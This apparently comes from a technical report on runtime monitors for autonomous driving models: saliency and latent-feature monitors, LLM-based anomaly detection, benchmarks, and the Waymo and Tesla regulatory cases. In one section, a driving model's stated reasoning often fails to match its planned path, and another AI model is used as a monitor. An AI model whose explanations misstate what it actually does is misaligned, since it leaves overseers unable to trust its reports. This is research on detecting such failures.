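NHTSA also asks which updates reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether they changed the rate of missed detections. It requests the thresholds for two versions of Tesla's visibility failsafe, along with counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. On August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the requests, including those about driver alerts and the trade-off between false alarms and misses. With both the thresholds and the scores from the crashes, investigators could tell whether the system failed to measure the glare or measured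 it but stayed just below the alarm threshold.

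## Predicting failure from inside the driving model

A driving model can fail on a clear, dry road because of gaps in its training, and a score based on visibility would give no warning. Several research groups therefore compute a scene score from the model itself. Many use its features, the internal numbers that its last layer turns into a path or a steering angle. Researchers hope these features contain signs of trouble that the final output lacks.

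### Novelty, learned errors and saliency

Feature novelty measures how much the current features differ from those of the training images. Engineers fit a probability distribution to the training features, usually a mixture of several bell curves, and use the negative logarithm of the probability density as the score:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = -\ln \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_k, \sigma_k)$$

Each curve has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$. Suppose one feature is near 0 on city streets and near 10 on motorways, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and half of the training images come from each. A value of 0 then scores 1.6, while a value of 5 scores 13.4 because it is far from both groups. A single bell curve fitted to the same images would be centred on 5, so 5 would get the lowest score.

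This method needs no examples of failure, but its score measures how unusual a scene is, which does not always match how likely the model is to make a mistake. An unusual shopfront may raise the score on an easy road, and the score stays low in a common situation that the model always gets wrong.

A learned error predictor is a small second network trained on the driving model's errors. Engineers run the finished driving model on recorded drives, mark the frames where it made a large error, and train the second network to predict those marks from the features. During driving, this network takes in the current frame's features and estimates the chance of error. It can learn only from the errors in the recordings, so it may have learned nothing about ladders if the recorded vehicles never encountered one.

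A saliency map, also called an attention map, shows how strongly each pixel in the image influences the model's output. The monitor condenses this map into one number, the saliency score, and raises an alarm if the score is unusual.

### ThirdEye and its precursor

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network to predict a driving model's steering error from its saliency maps alone. The driving model was PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that calculates a steering angle from a front camera image. They deliberately trained PilotNet poorly so that it would make enough errors for the second network to learn from.

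For comparison, Mohseni and colleagues trained the same predictor on camera images instead of saliency maps. On slight turns, the predictor caught 42% of PilotNet's errors above five degrees with saliency maps and 18% with images. On the sharpest turns, both versions caught 68%. They call these results preliminary and report no false alarm rates, so the version that used maps may have caught more failures simply by raising more alarms.

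Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, developed a saliency monitor that learns only from normal driving. It monitors DAVE-2, a similar NVIDIA network that steers up to 25 degrees left or right. For each image $x$, an algorithm called SmoothGrad calculates how much the steering angle $f$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. These derivatives fluctuate sharply, so SmoothGrad adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to 20 copies of the image and averages the results:

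$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

ThirdEye can turn this map into a score by averaging its values, averaging their change since the previous frame, or measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the map. The autoencoder is a network that compresses each map to two numbers and then rebuilds it. It is trained only on maps from normal driving, so it should rebuild unusual maps less accurately.

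The published description of two of these scores is puzzling. Stocco and colleagues expect attention to become weaker and more scattered before a failure, which would lower the average, yet ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score is high. Their formula for the change between frames adds positive and negative differences, so if a bright patch moved from a lane marking to a tree, the differences would cancel and the score would be zero. The method also requires positive scores, so the software may use absolute differences instead.

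To set the threshold, ThirdEye takes the highest or the average score in each short window of normal driving and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to those values. The threshold is the 95th percentile of that curve. If the window scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold would be about 0.15. ThirdEye would raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal windows, or about one every 20 seconds with the one-second windows used in the tests.

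The researchers tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator, on a car travelling at 30 mph. DAVE-2 had learned to drive in sunshine, and they ran it for 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or changed light. They also ran 20 sunny laps with faulty versions of DAVE-2, produced by errors such as wrong training labels. The car left the track 349 times in total. ThirdEye had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds beforehand; the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. The table gives averages over these lead times, using the highest score in each window. SelfOracle is an older monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images.

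| Score | All tests: precision | Recall | Faulty networks: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average | 55% | 89% | 82% | 100% |
| ThirdEye, change | 44% | 99% | 69% | 100% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction | 44% | 96% | 69% | 100% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 48% | 74% |

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle in extreme weather is hard to judge. Stocco and colleagues report an F3 score, which gives recall more weight than precision, of 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle. But SelfOracle's published precision of 23% and recall of 87% would give an F3 of 68%. Averaging over separate weather conditions could produce this difference, but the claimed improvement of 142% depends on the 33% figure.

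The faulty networks provide a better argument for using internal data. On a sunny lap, the camera images look normal until the car leaves the road, so SelfOracle has little to detect. ThirdEye can detect a fault in the network itself, but the researchers set its threshold with the healthy version of DAVE-2. A company that unknowingly installed a faulty network would set the threshold with that network's maps, and the fault might then look normal.

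All the failures involved a car leaving its track, so the tests don't show whether ThirdEye would react to a ladder.

### Whether attention maps explain the model

Stocco and colleagues assume that attention maps contain information about how a network makes its decisions. In their example, the map highlights the edges of the lane during normal driving and partly shifts to the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. Researchers dispute how far such maps can be trusted, although this shift looks like a sensible explanation of the failure.

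One test of a saliency map is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. The network can no longer do its task, so the map should change completely. In 2018 sanity checks that Mohseni and colleagues cite, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from some methods barely changed. Those maps depended more on edges in the image than on what the network had learned. Plain gradients, which SmoothGrad averages, did better.

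Gradients can still be misleading. Suppose a network brakes fully whenever its evidence for a pedestrian exceeds 0.5, and the current evidence is 0.9. A small change to the pedestrian's pixels would not affect the braking, so the gradient map would be blank there, even though the pedestrian is the reason for braking.

Equally good models can also produce different explanations of the same scene, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Suppose every training road has the same width, so either edge of the lane is enough to calculate the steering angle. One model might use only the left edge and another only the right. They would steer identically on these roads, but their maps would highlight opposite sides. Each map would correctly describe its own model without showing which edge a vehicle needs to drive. The difference would matter if snow covered the left edge, because only the first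 model relies on it.

A monitor can work without a correct explanation, as long as its score rises before failures. But engineers may have to set a new threshold after each software update, even if the new model drives as well as the old one. They also need to know whether the map predicts failures better than simpler data. Stocco and colleagues compared ThirdEye with a monitor of camera images, but not with one that used DAVE-2's steering angles, which might become erratic before the car leaves the road.

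### An audit of internal monitors

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) made this kind of comparison for two other models in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. VAD, an end-to-end planner, turns camera images into a path without a separate perception system. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. For each model, they tested feature novelty and a learned error predictor. They then tested whether the internal features improved a monitor that already had the model's outputs and other data available outside the model.

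VAD plans six points over the next three seconds. By the audit's main measure, a plan failed if these points were on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took in the recording. A predictor of these failures that used 512 of VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.868. Another used 24 numbers describing the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path, and reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to these 24 numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.917.

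Whether the internal features seemed useful depended on what they were compared with. When the audit also counted predicted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844, below the 0.900 for the planned path, vehicle state and command together. They scored higher than the path and command (0.815) and the state and command (0.753).

Feature novelty was almost useless for predicting VAD's failures, with an AUROC of 0.500 for front-camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features.

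#### Tests against circularity

Using the planned path to predict errors in that same path is partly circular. If VAD plans a speed 10% too high, the average error over the six points is about 2.6 metres at 15 m/s, which counts as a failure, but only 0.9 metres at 5 m/s. A monitor could therefore score well by flagging fast driving. Many of VAD's errors were in speed or timing. After three seconds, 79.2% of planned positions were more than a metre too far forward or back, while 31.5% were more than a metre off to the side.

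Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other definitions of failure. In two of them, the correct answer depended on information that the 24-number monitor lacked: the later positions of vehicles and pedestrians, and the edges of the road. The table gives AUROC:

| Failure | Internal features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
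| Sideways error over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction wrong by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | |
| Contact with the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Internal features gave no statistically clear improvement under any of these definitions. The table has no combined result for distance from road users, so contact with the road edge is the more complete test.

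Neither monitor was good at predicting when the driving model would plan a path too close to a road user, which is more dangerous than departing from a recorded drive.

The scores for predicting direction errors make the monitors look much better than they are. The driving command alone scored 0.795, because VAD gets the direction wrong more often in turns than on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, without learning which turns VAD would get wrong.

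#### Results for LaneSegNet

For LaneSegNet, a failure was an average gap of more than half a metre between the predicted and real lanes. Feature novelty was more useful here, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. The best learned predictor using internal features reached 0.780, while a predictor using only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn reached 0.825. The latter used 167 numbers describing properties such as confidence, curvature and whether the two sides of a lane stayed a consistent distance apart. A badly drawn lane may have an implausible shape, which a monitor can detect without access to the network.

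In the audit, adding the internal features to this predictor changed its AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Training the two predictors separately and combining their scores raised AUROC by only 0.0069, and that confidence interval also included zero.

The LaneSegNet test counted only lanes that the audit could match to real ones, so if the model missed a lane completely, its score did not change.

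#### What the audit leaves open

Advani and colleagues make no claim about autonomous driving models in general, and internal features might still help with other models or with a more complex monitor than the small networks in the audit. The audit also used recorded drives, so VAD's planned path never affected what happened next.

The audit did not test unknown objects either. Its measure of distance from road users included vehicles and pedestrians, but not ladders. Suppose VAD misses a ladder and plans a straight path over it at a steady speed. The state, command and path could be identical to those on an empty road, so a monitor given only those 24 numbers could not detect the problem. The internal features might contain some trace of the ladder, but the audit provides no evidence either way. Its poor results for novelty don't rule out such a trace, because it did not test VAD on scenes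 chosen to be unlike its training data.

### Models without a class list

In a conventional system, software can attach an unknown-object flag to a pixel, a box or a cluster of lidar points. DAVE-2 outputs only a steering angle, so it has none of these to flag. It also has no list of known classes, so an unknown object cannot be defined as something outside that list. A ladder can still differ from anything in the training data. DAVE-2 may steer around it or straight over it, and the output is an ordinary steering angle either way.

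Some end-to-end models keep part of the older structure. VAD, for example, has internal entries for nearby road users, each with a confidence level, and features that describe the map. Those entries can omit a ladder, just as an ordinary object list can.

An internal scene score could partly replace the flag, but it would show only that the scene is unusual, not where the object is. The planner could use the score to slow down or stop, but steering around the ladder would require a separate detector, such as a lidar check.

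Perception Simplex, the braking override described earlier, compares lidar obstacles with the main system's object list, but a model such as DAVE-2 has no such list. Engineers could instead check whether the vehicle's planned path passes through an obstacle, which would work with any kind of planning model. Argus, a monitor by Wang and colleagues, similarly compares an end-to-end planner's path with the predicted movement of surrounding road users and gives control to a fallback if it finds a hazard.

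Vision-language-action models offer another possible flag because they produce text as well as a path. One such model output "the trash bin encroaching into our lane" as the reason for moving left. Trash bins are not among the 19 classes of Cityscapes, but free-form text can still include them. The text is useful as a flag only if it is accurate and the model's path reflects it.

### Checking stated reasoning against the path

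In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested both conditions on Alpamayo 1.5, the NVIDIA model that mentioned the trash bin. The model has 10 billion parameters and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short statement of the planned manoeuvre and the reason for it. They ran it in a simulator that reconstructs real drives and collected 150 pairs of statements and paths.

They first judged the statements by hand, counting a statement as reliable if the scene supported its reason, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning made sense. Only 100 of the 150 were reliable. Of the 50 that failed, 43 gave a reason that the scene did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the statements about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

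The researchers then compared the reliable statements with the paths. In 26 of the 100 cases, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatched paths were harmless.

Yu and colleagues' monitor gives the statement and a numerical description of the path to another AI model, which rates how well they match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The comparison is difficult, as the statement about the trash bin shows. The plan was to move left, and the vehicle moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road bent right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the vehicle was initially heading, which seems to contradict the plan.

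The monitor therefore also uses a detailed map to calculate the vehicle's position within its lane. This information made all four AI models that the researchers tried as judges more accurate. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised false alarms on four of the 74 matching pairs. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

Speed is a problem because Alpamayo plans a new path ten times per second. The service used to run Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't report the delay for each answer. Of two other judges, one took about 4 seconds per path and the other about 30. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

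The monitor would also miss an error shared by the statement and the path. If Alpamayo failed to detect a ladder, it might generate a statement that it was keeping its lane because the road was clear, along with a matching straight path. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their statements. Checking statements against the scene would help, but people did this in the study, and a moving vehicle would need software to do it.

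Even when a model's statement matches its path, the model may have chosen that path for other reasons. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while the reasoning of another driving model, ORION, did not. Engineers would have to repeat this test for each new model before treating its text as a record of how it decides.

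### Concept explanations on a real vehicle

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) builds the explanation into the calculation of the car's path. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues developed it with the robotaxi company Motional and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

Motional's experimental planner generates several possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and chooses the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final scoring step with two new layers. The first converts the internal features for each path into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second calculates the path's score from those values alone. The researchers trained the new layers to recognise labelled types of scene and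 to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, adding the layers changed the planner's driving scores by less than 1%.

The concepts were often wrong about the scene. On average, CW-Net recognised 77% of the scenes that belonged to a concept, but its precision was only 23%. A concept that is wrong about the scene can still correctly explain the planner's choice, and tests on a real vehicle showed how this can be useful.

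In one test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone because the planner was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car stopped. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place.

In another test, the car stopped near a parking area where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the area itself had caused the stop, but CW-Net gave a high value to "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car started driving again.

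The most worrying case involved a cyclist. CW-Net's value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, although perception had detected the cyclist. The planner lacked suitable input data about cyclists and chose paths that would have hit one, but a separate rule-based system overrode it and always stopped the car safely. The driver had noticed the low value and begun engaging the automated system at lower speeds. The case also shows that CW-Net explains only the planner's choice, which other parts of the vehicle can override.

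Accounts of the tests differ slightly. The 2024 preprint places them on a closed course or private lot, while Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team collected data on a private track and public roads around Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes vehicle tests on a private track and online studies based on situations recorded on Las Vegas roads.

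For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues also showed the three situations to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken assumptions at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. The explanations helped people reject a wrong answer, which is easier than predicting a new failure from the driver's seat.

Kenny and colleagues describe the explanations as causally faithful because the path's score depends only on the concept values. But the concept names may be misleading. The concept layer is also trained to reproduce the original planner's choices, so the value called "approaching stopped vehicle" may include other information that helps predict when to brake. This is a real concern because that value has low precision.

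CW-Net was designed to inform people, but software could use the same data to raise an alarm. In the cyclist test, perception had listed a cyclist while the value of the planner's cyclist concept was almost zero, and a simple program could have detected the conflict. The program could not detect a similar conflict over a ladder unless engineers had added a suitable concept. CW-Net's concepts are another fixed list, and the planner must use them to score every path.

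## Scenes whose objects are recognised but whose meaning is missed

Suppose road workers have closed the right-hand lane of a motorway. An approaching autonomous vehicle correctly identifies and locates the warning sign, the cones, two workers and their truck. A human driver would understand from the arrangement that the lane is closed, but the vehicle's planner may receive only a list of objects to avoid, with a long stretch of empty road behind the cones. This is a typical semantic anomaly, a scene in which the vehicle recognises each object but misses what they mean together.

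### Why object scores stay low

An object-level OOD score measures how unfamiliar each object looks. If $x_i$ is the appearance of object $i$ and $s$ is the score a detector gives it, a simple score for the whole scene is the highest of them:

$$S = \max_i s(x_i)$$

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5, the sign scores 0.06 and every other object scores less. The scene then scores 0.06, too low to raise the alarm. It would score the same if the cones were stacked on the truck and the lane were open, because the formula doesn't include the objects' positions. A better detector would identify each object with more confidence, which would lower the scene's score further.

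The lidar checks described earlier don't solve this either. They detect the cones as obstacles, but the road behind them is flat and free. Cones beside a closed lane may stand 30 metres apart, leaving gaps a car can drive through, and a closed ramp may have only a sign at its edge. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) argues that OOD detection has to cover interactions between agents and the surrounding context as well as the distribution of the data.

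A vehicle can also recognise an object correctly but misunderstand its role in the scene. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used the CARLA simulator to recreate two failures of Tesla cars. One involved a realistic stop sign on a billboard, and the other a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. A detector would be right to identify a stop sign or traffic light in these scenes, but neither is an instruction to the driver.

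The researchers' method lists the detected objects in words and prompts a large language model (LLM) to assess whether anything in the scene could cause trouble. The LLM identified the stop sign on the billboard as only a picture and the traffic lights on the truck as cargo. It also classed ordinary stop signs and traffic lights as normal. But its answers for the billboard and the truck, the two failure cases, changed with the order of the scene description. In one run it classed the billboard as normal because "the vehicle should be able to recognize and obey stop signs."

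### AESOP's fast check

An LLM that reasons in sentences may take seconds to answer, and the vehicle keeps moving during that time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this delay with AESOP, a system that runs a fast check continuously and calls the slow LLM only when the check raises an alarm.

The fast check begins with an object detector, OWL-ViT, that accepts free-form descriptions. Software turns its detections into a short text, and a language model converts the text into a vector, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. AESOP compares this vector $e_t$ with a stored set $D$ of vectors from scenes that the robot handled safely:

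$$s(e_t) = -\max_{e \in D} \cos(e, e_t)$$

A score near −1 means the robot has a very similar scene in its records. AESOP compares each stored scene with the rest and sets the threshold so that 95% of them score below it. If the threshold is −0.93, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes, while one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.88 scores −0.88 and raises an alarm. The published tests use the five closest matches, but the number of matches made little difference.

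Sinha and colleagues tested the check on the CARLA scenes with billboards and transported traffic lights. They compared it with direct questions to LLMs and with two conventional OOD methods, SCOD and Mahalanobis distance, applied to the car's object detector:

| Method | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Object detector | 40% | 13% |
| SCOD | Object detector | 40% | 6% |
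| GPT-4, asked directly | List of objects | 74% | 19% |
| AESOP with MPNet | Correct list of objects | 69% | 5% |
| AESOP with Mistral | Correct list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning in steps | Image | 89% | 10% |
| AESOP with CLIP | Image | 86% | 5% |
| AESOP with CLIP, new routes | Image | 99% | 57% |

The conventional methods missed most of the anomalies, as expected from the argument about object scores. However, the comparison favours AESOP's text versions, because the researchers gave them the true list of objects instead of OWL-ViT's output. In the simulator, OWL-ViT sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as an image of a stop sign, and the check depends on telling the two apart.

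The last row shows a weakness of checks that work directly on images. When the stored scenes came only from routes that never passed an anomalous object, CLIP raised a false alarm on more than half of the normal scenes. Its embeddings mix meaning with appearance, so it flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

Variety in the stored scenes mattered more than their number. In tests on text descriptions, accuracy rose steadily as the scenes covered more kinds of object and situation, but much more slowly as the researchers added examples at random.

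The check can miss a lane closure even when the record is varied. A fleet that has often driven safely past roadworks has stored many scenes with cones, workers and trucks. If the description of a new scene doesn't mention that the cones cross the vehicle's own lane, its embedding may match those safe scenes so closely that the check doesn't flag it. The language model can interpret the arrangement of the cones only if the detector or the text has captured it.

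### Time for the slow stage

After an alarm, AESOP sends the scene description to an LLM, which decides whether the vehicle should continue or switch to one of several recovery plans prepared by engineers. Sinha and colleagues tested this decision with text descriptions of anomalies facing an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose a recovery plan for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it chose one for only 65% of the dangerous anomalies.

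The planner has to keep the recovery plans possible until the LLM responds. AESOP calculates a normal path and a path to each recovery area, and requires all the recovery paths to share the same first section, which lasts as long as the LLM's slowest expected response. If the alarm sounds, the vehicle follows the shared section, usually slowing down, and can still take any of the recovery paths when the response arrives.

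In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the LLM chose. An earlier planner that ignored the LLM's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a recovery path only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. On the real drone's computer, the researchers measured these average delays, which the table converts into the distance a car covers at 65 mph:

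| Step | Delay | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.025 s | 0.7 m |
| Embedding with MPNet | 0.028 s | 0.8 m |
| Embedding with Mistral | 0.32 s | 9 m |
| Step-by-step answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 90 m |
| Step-by-step answer from GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 549 m |

AESOP's claimed rate of 20 checks per second applies to MPNet, which caught 69% of the CARLA anomalies. Mistral caught 95% but takes about ten times as long. The slow stage has the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. With the GPT-4 reasoning that performed best, a vehicle on a motorway would travel half a kilometre before getting an answer. Newer models may be faster, but part of the delay came from the connection to the cloud, which a vehicle can lose. AESOP's mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the assumed time and the recovery areas are safe.

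### FORTRESS and generated fallback goals

AESOP's recovery areas come from a list fixed in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for them in the robot's current surroundings. Engineers give it a general strategy, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car or "empty flat roofs" for a drone. During normal operation, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text, points to matching places in the camera image. FORTRESS uses depth data to convert these points into positions, then stores them.

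It also asks a reasoning model what could go wrong in the area and receives short phrases such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". To judge a place, it measures how far the description $\omega$ of nearby objects lies from each phrase $\phi$:

$$d(\omega, \phi) = 1 - \cos(e_\omega, e_\phi)$$

The place counts as unsafe if this distance is below a threshold based on descriptions of safe scenes. In one experiment with a walking robot, the threshold for "Worker Injury" let the robot treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, the distance might be 0.52 for the ladder, 0.47 for the person and 0.31 for the person on the ladder, with a threshold of 0.40. None of the three would have counted as unusual under an object-level score.

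When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS searches for a path to a stored place that avoids both solid obstacles and unsafe areas. If it finds none, it tries another place. Because the slow models have already run, the safety check takes 0.011 seconds and the path search 1.28 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car would cover about 38 metres during these two steps.

Ganai and colleagues tested the safety check on written descriptions of scenes around a self-driving taxi. With an embedding model from OpenAI, it flagged 83% of the unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly, flagged every unsafe scene but accepted only 23% of the safe ones, so a taxi relying on it would rarely move. The check's performance depends heavily on the embedding model. On data from the walking robot, it flagged only 51% of unsafe scenes with OpenAI's model, but 82% with Qwen2.

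The motion planning tests involved drones, not cars. In CARLA, FORTRESS found a safe path to a rooftop in more than 90% of attempts, and the rest failed because every roof had something unsafe on it. A drone using a planner based on AESOP flew close to people and fire engines. Another planner, which kept 4 metres from every detected object, often found no path.

FORTRESS would be harder to apply on a motorway. The VLM takes 5.8 seconds to identify fallback places, and a car at 65 mph travels 169 metres in that time, so it would already have passed a place that was 150 metres ahead when the VLM started. FORTRESS also assumes that its goals stay still, which rules out merging into a lane of moving traffic. A closed lane can also look like an ideal vacant shoulder, and FORTRESS would reject it only if it could correctly interpret the cones and workers, which the driving software had failed to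 do.

### How well models read driving scenes

These methods need a model whose judgement of a scene depends on what the cameras show. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 12 VLMs 20,498 questions about driving, with clear images, 15 kinds of degraded image, and no image at all. Without an image, the models often gave plausible answers that scored about as well as their answers with clear images.

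In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "Going Straight" was the correct answer to about 79% of questions about the vehicle's own next movement, so a vision-language model (VLM) could score well by guessing that answer every time. They rebalanced these answers for their benchmark. They also found that models acknowledged a degraded image only when asked about it directly. A VLM used to judge scenes might therefore describe a foggy road confidently without mentioning the fog.

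A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes GPT-4o's response to a truck carrying a traffic light. GPT-4o flagged the scene because the truck seemed out of line with the road, and its only comment on the light was that the colour was unclear. This answer would be marked correct in a test that counts only verdicts, but a vehicle that acted on the stated reason might give the truck more room and still obey the light. GPT-4o also judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal, and its response described the sign as a useful safety reminder.

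Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, separate the reading of objects, scenes and decisions. Their benchmark has 6,650 questions about images from three driving datasets, with answers from two experienced drivers and a third person to settle disagreements. The table shows the percentage scores of the two commercial models and the best open one:

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 72B |
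|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| State of a given object | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 |
| Weather and light | 92.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Special factors, such as roadworks | 46.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Best action | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 |
| Safety of a given action | 51.9 | 55.1 | 38.2 |

All three models did worst, or nearly worst, on questions about special factors, which are the ones a scene judge most needs to answer. GPT-4.1 scored twice as high on questions about weather and light, even though both kinds of question can have several correct answers, which makes them harder to get fully right.

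Tang and colleagues also put together 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes and asked the models for the best action in each scene. Almost all the models got both scenes in a pair right less often than would be expected from their accuracy on single scenes if their errors were independent. This suggests that they relied on the general look of a scene and missed the detail that should have changed the decision, much as a driver on a familiar road might not notice that the cones had moved into the lane.

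These results probably understate what the best models could do in late 2026, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. They are still a reason to test any newer model specifically on roadworks and emergency scenes, since an average over all six kinds of question, such as GPT-4.1's 64.8%, would hide the weakness.

### Waymo's freeway incursions

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its robotaxis in Arizona and California entered freeway construction zones, some after passing signs saying a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his robotaxi had sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. Police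 chased the car, which eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had stopped all service in four southern cities a day earlier because of extreme weather and cars entering floodwater.

On June 12, Waymo reported a recall of 3,871 driving systems to NHTSA because their software could let a vehicle enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed (NHTSA letter, 2026). The recall covered only vehicles able to use freeways without a driver. Starting June 16, Waymo installed an update to detect when a vehicle was in a construction zone and to avoid entering one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026).

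Waymo later returned to freeways and added Austin in September. In early November, its vehicles entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame and tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, the two incidents mentioned earlier. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on November 11, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noting that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

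Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, and on November 19 it filed two more recalls. Together they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed an update for it on November 6.

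The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision behind the second recall. A Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The vehicle apparently stopped treating the instruction as in force. A vehicle therefore has to recognise a hand signal in each camera image and also retain the signal's meaning after the officer disappears from view.

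### Two causes in the recall wording

According to Waymo's June filing, as quoted by Just Auto, a vehicle might enter a zone by "inappropriately prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "and/or" by failing to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a semantic anomaly, but setting the wrong priority is a planning error, which can occur even when the system understands the scene.

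Suppose a lorry drifts towards a robotaxi beside a closed lane. The system has recognised the closure, but its planner assigns a penalty of 80 to staying next to the lorry and 50 to entering the closed lane, so the robotaxi enters the lane. If the system hasn't recognised the closure, the penalty for entering is close to zero, and the robotaxi might enter the lane just to overtake. A scene judge such as AESOP could correct the second error but not the first, which requires different penalties or a rule against entering a work zone.

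It is unclear from the wording how many incidents had each cause. Avoiding a hazard could explain why a vehicle entered a zone, but it explains less well why the vehicle kept driving at speed once the hazard had passed. A vehicle that recognised it was among workers should have slowed down. Some failure of recognition therefore seems likely in at least some of the incidents. Waymo's June update is consistent with this, as it included detecting that a vehicle was already inside a zone.

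### Average safety and repeated failures

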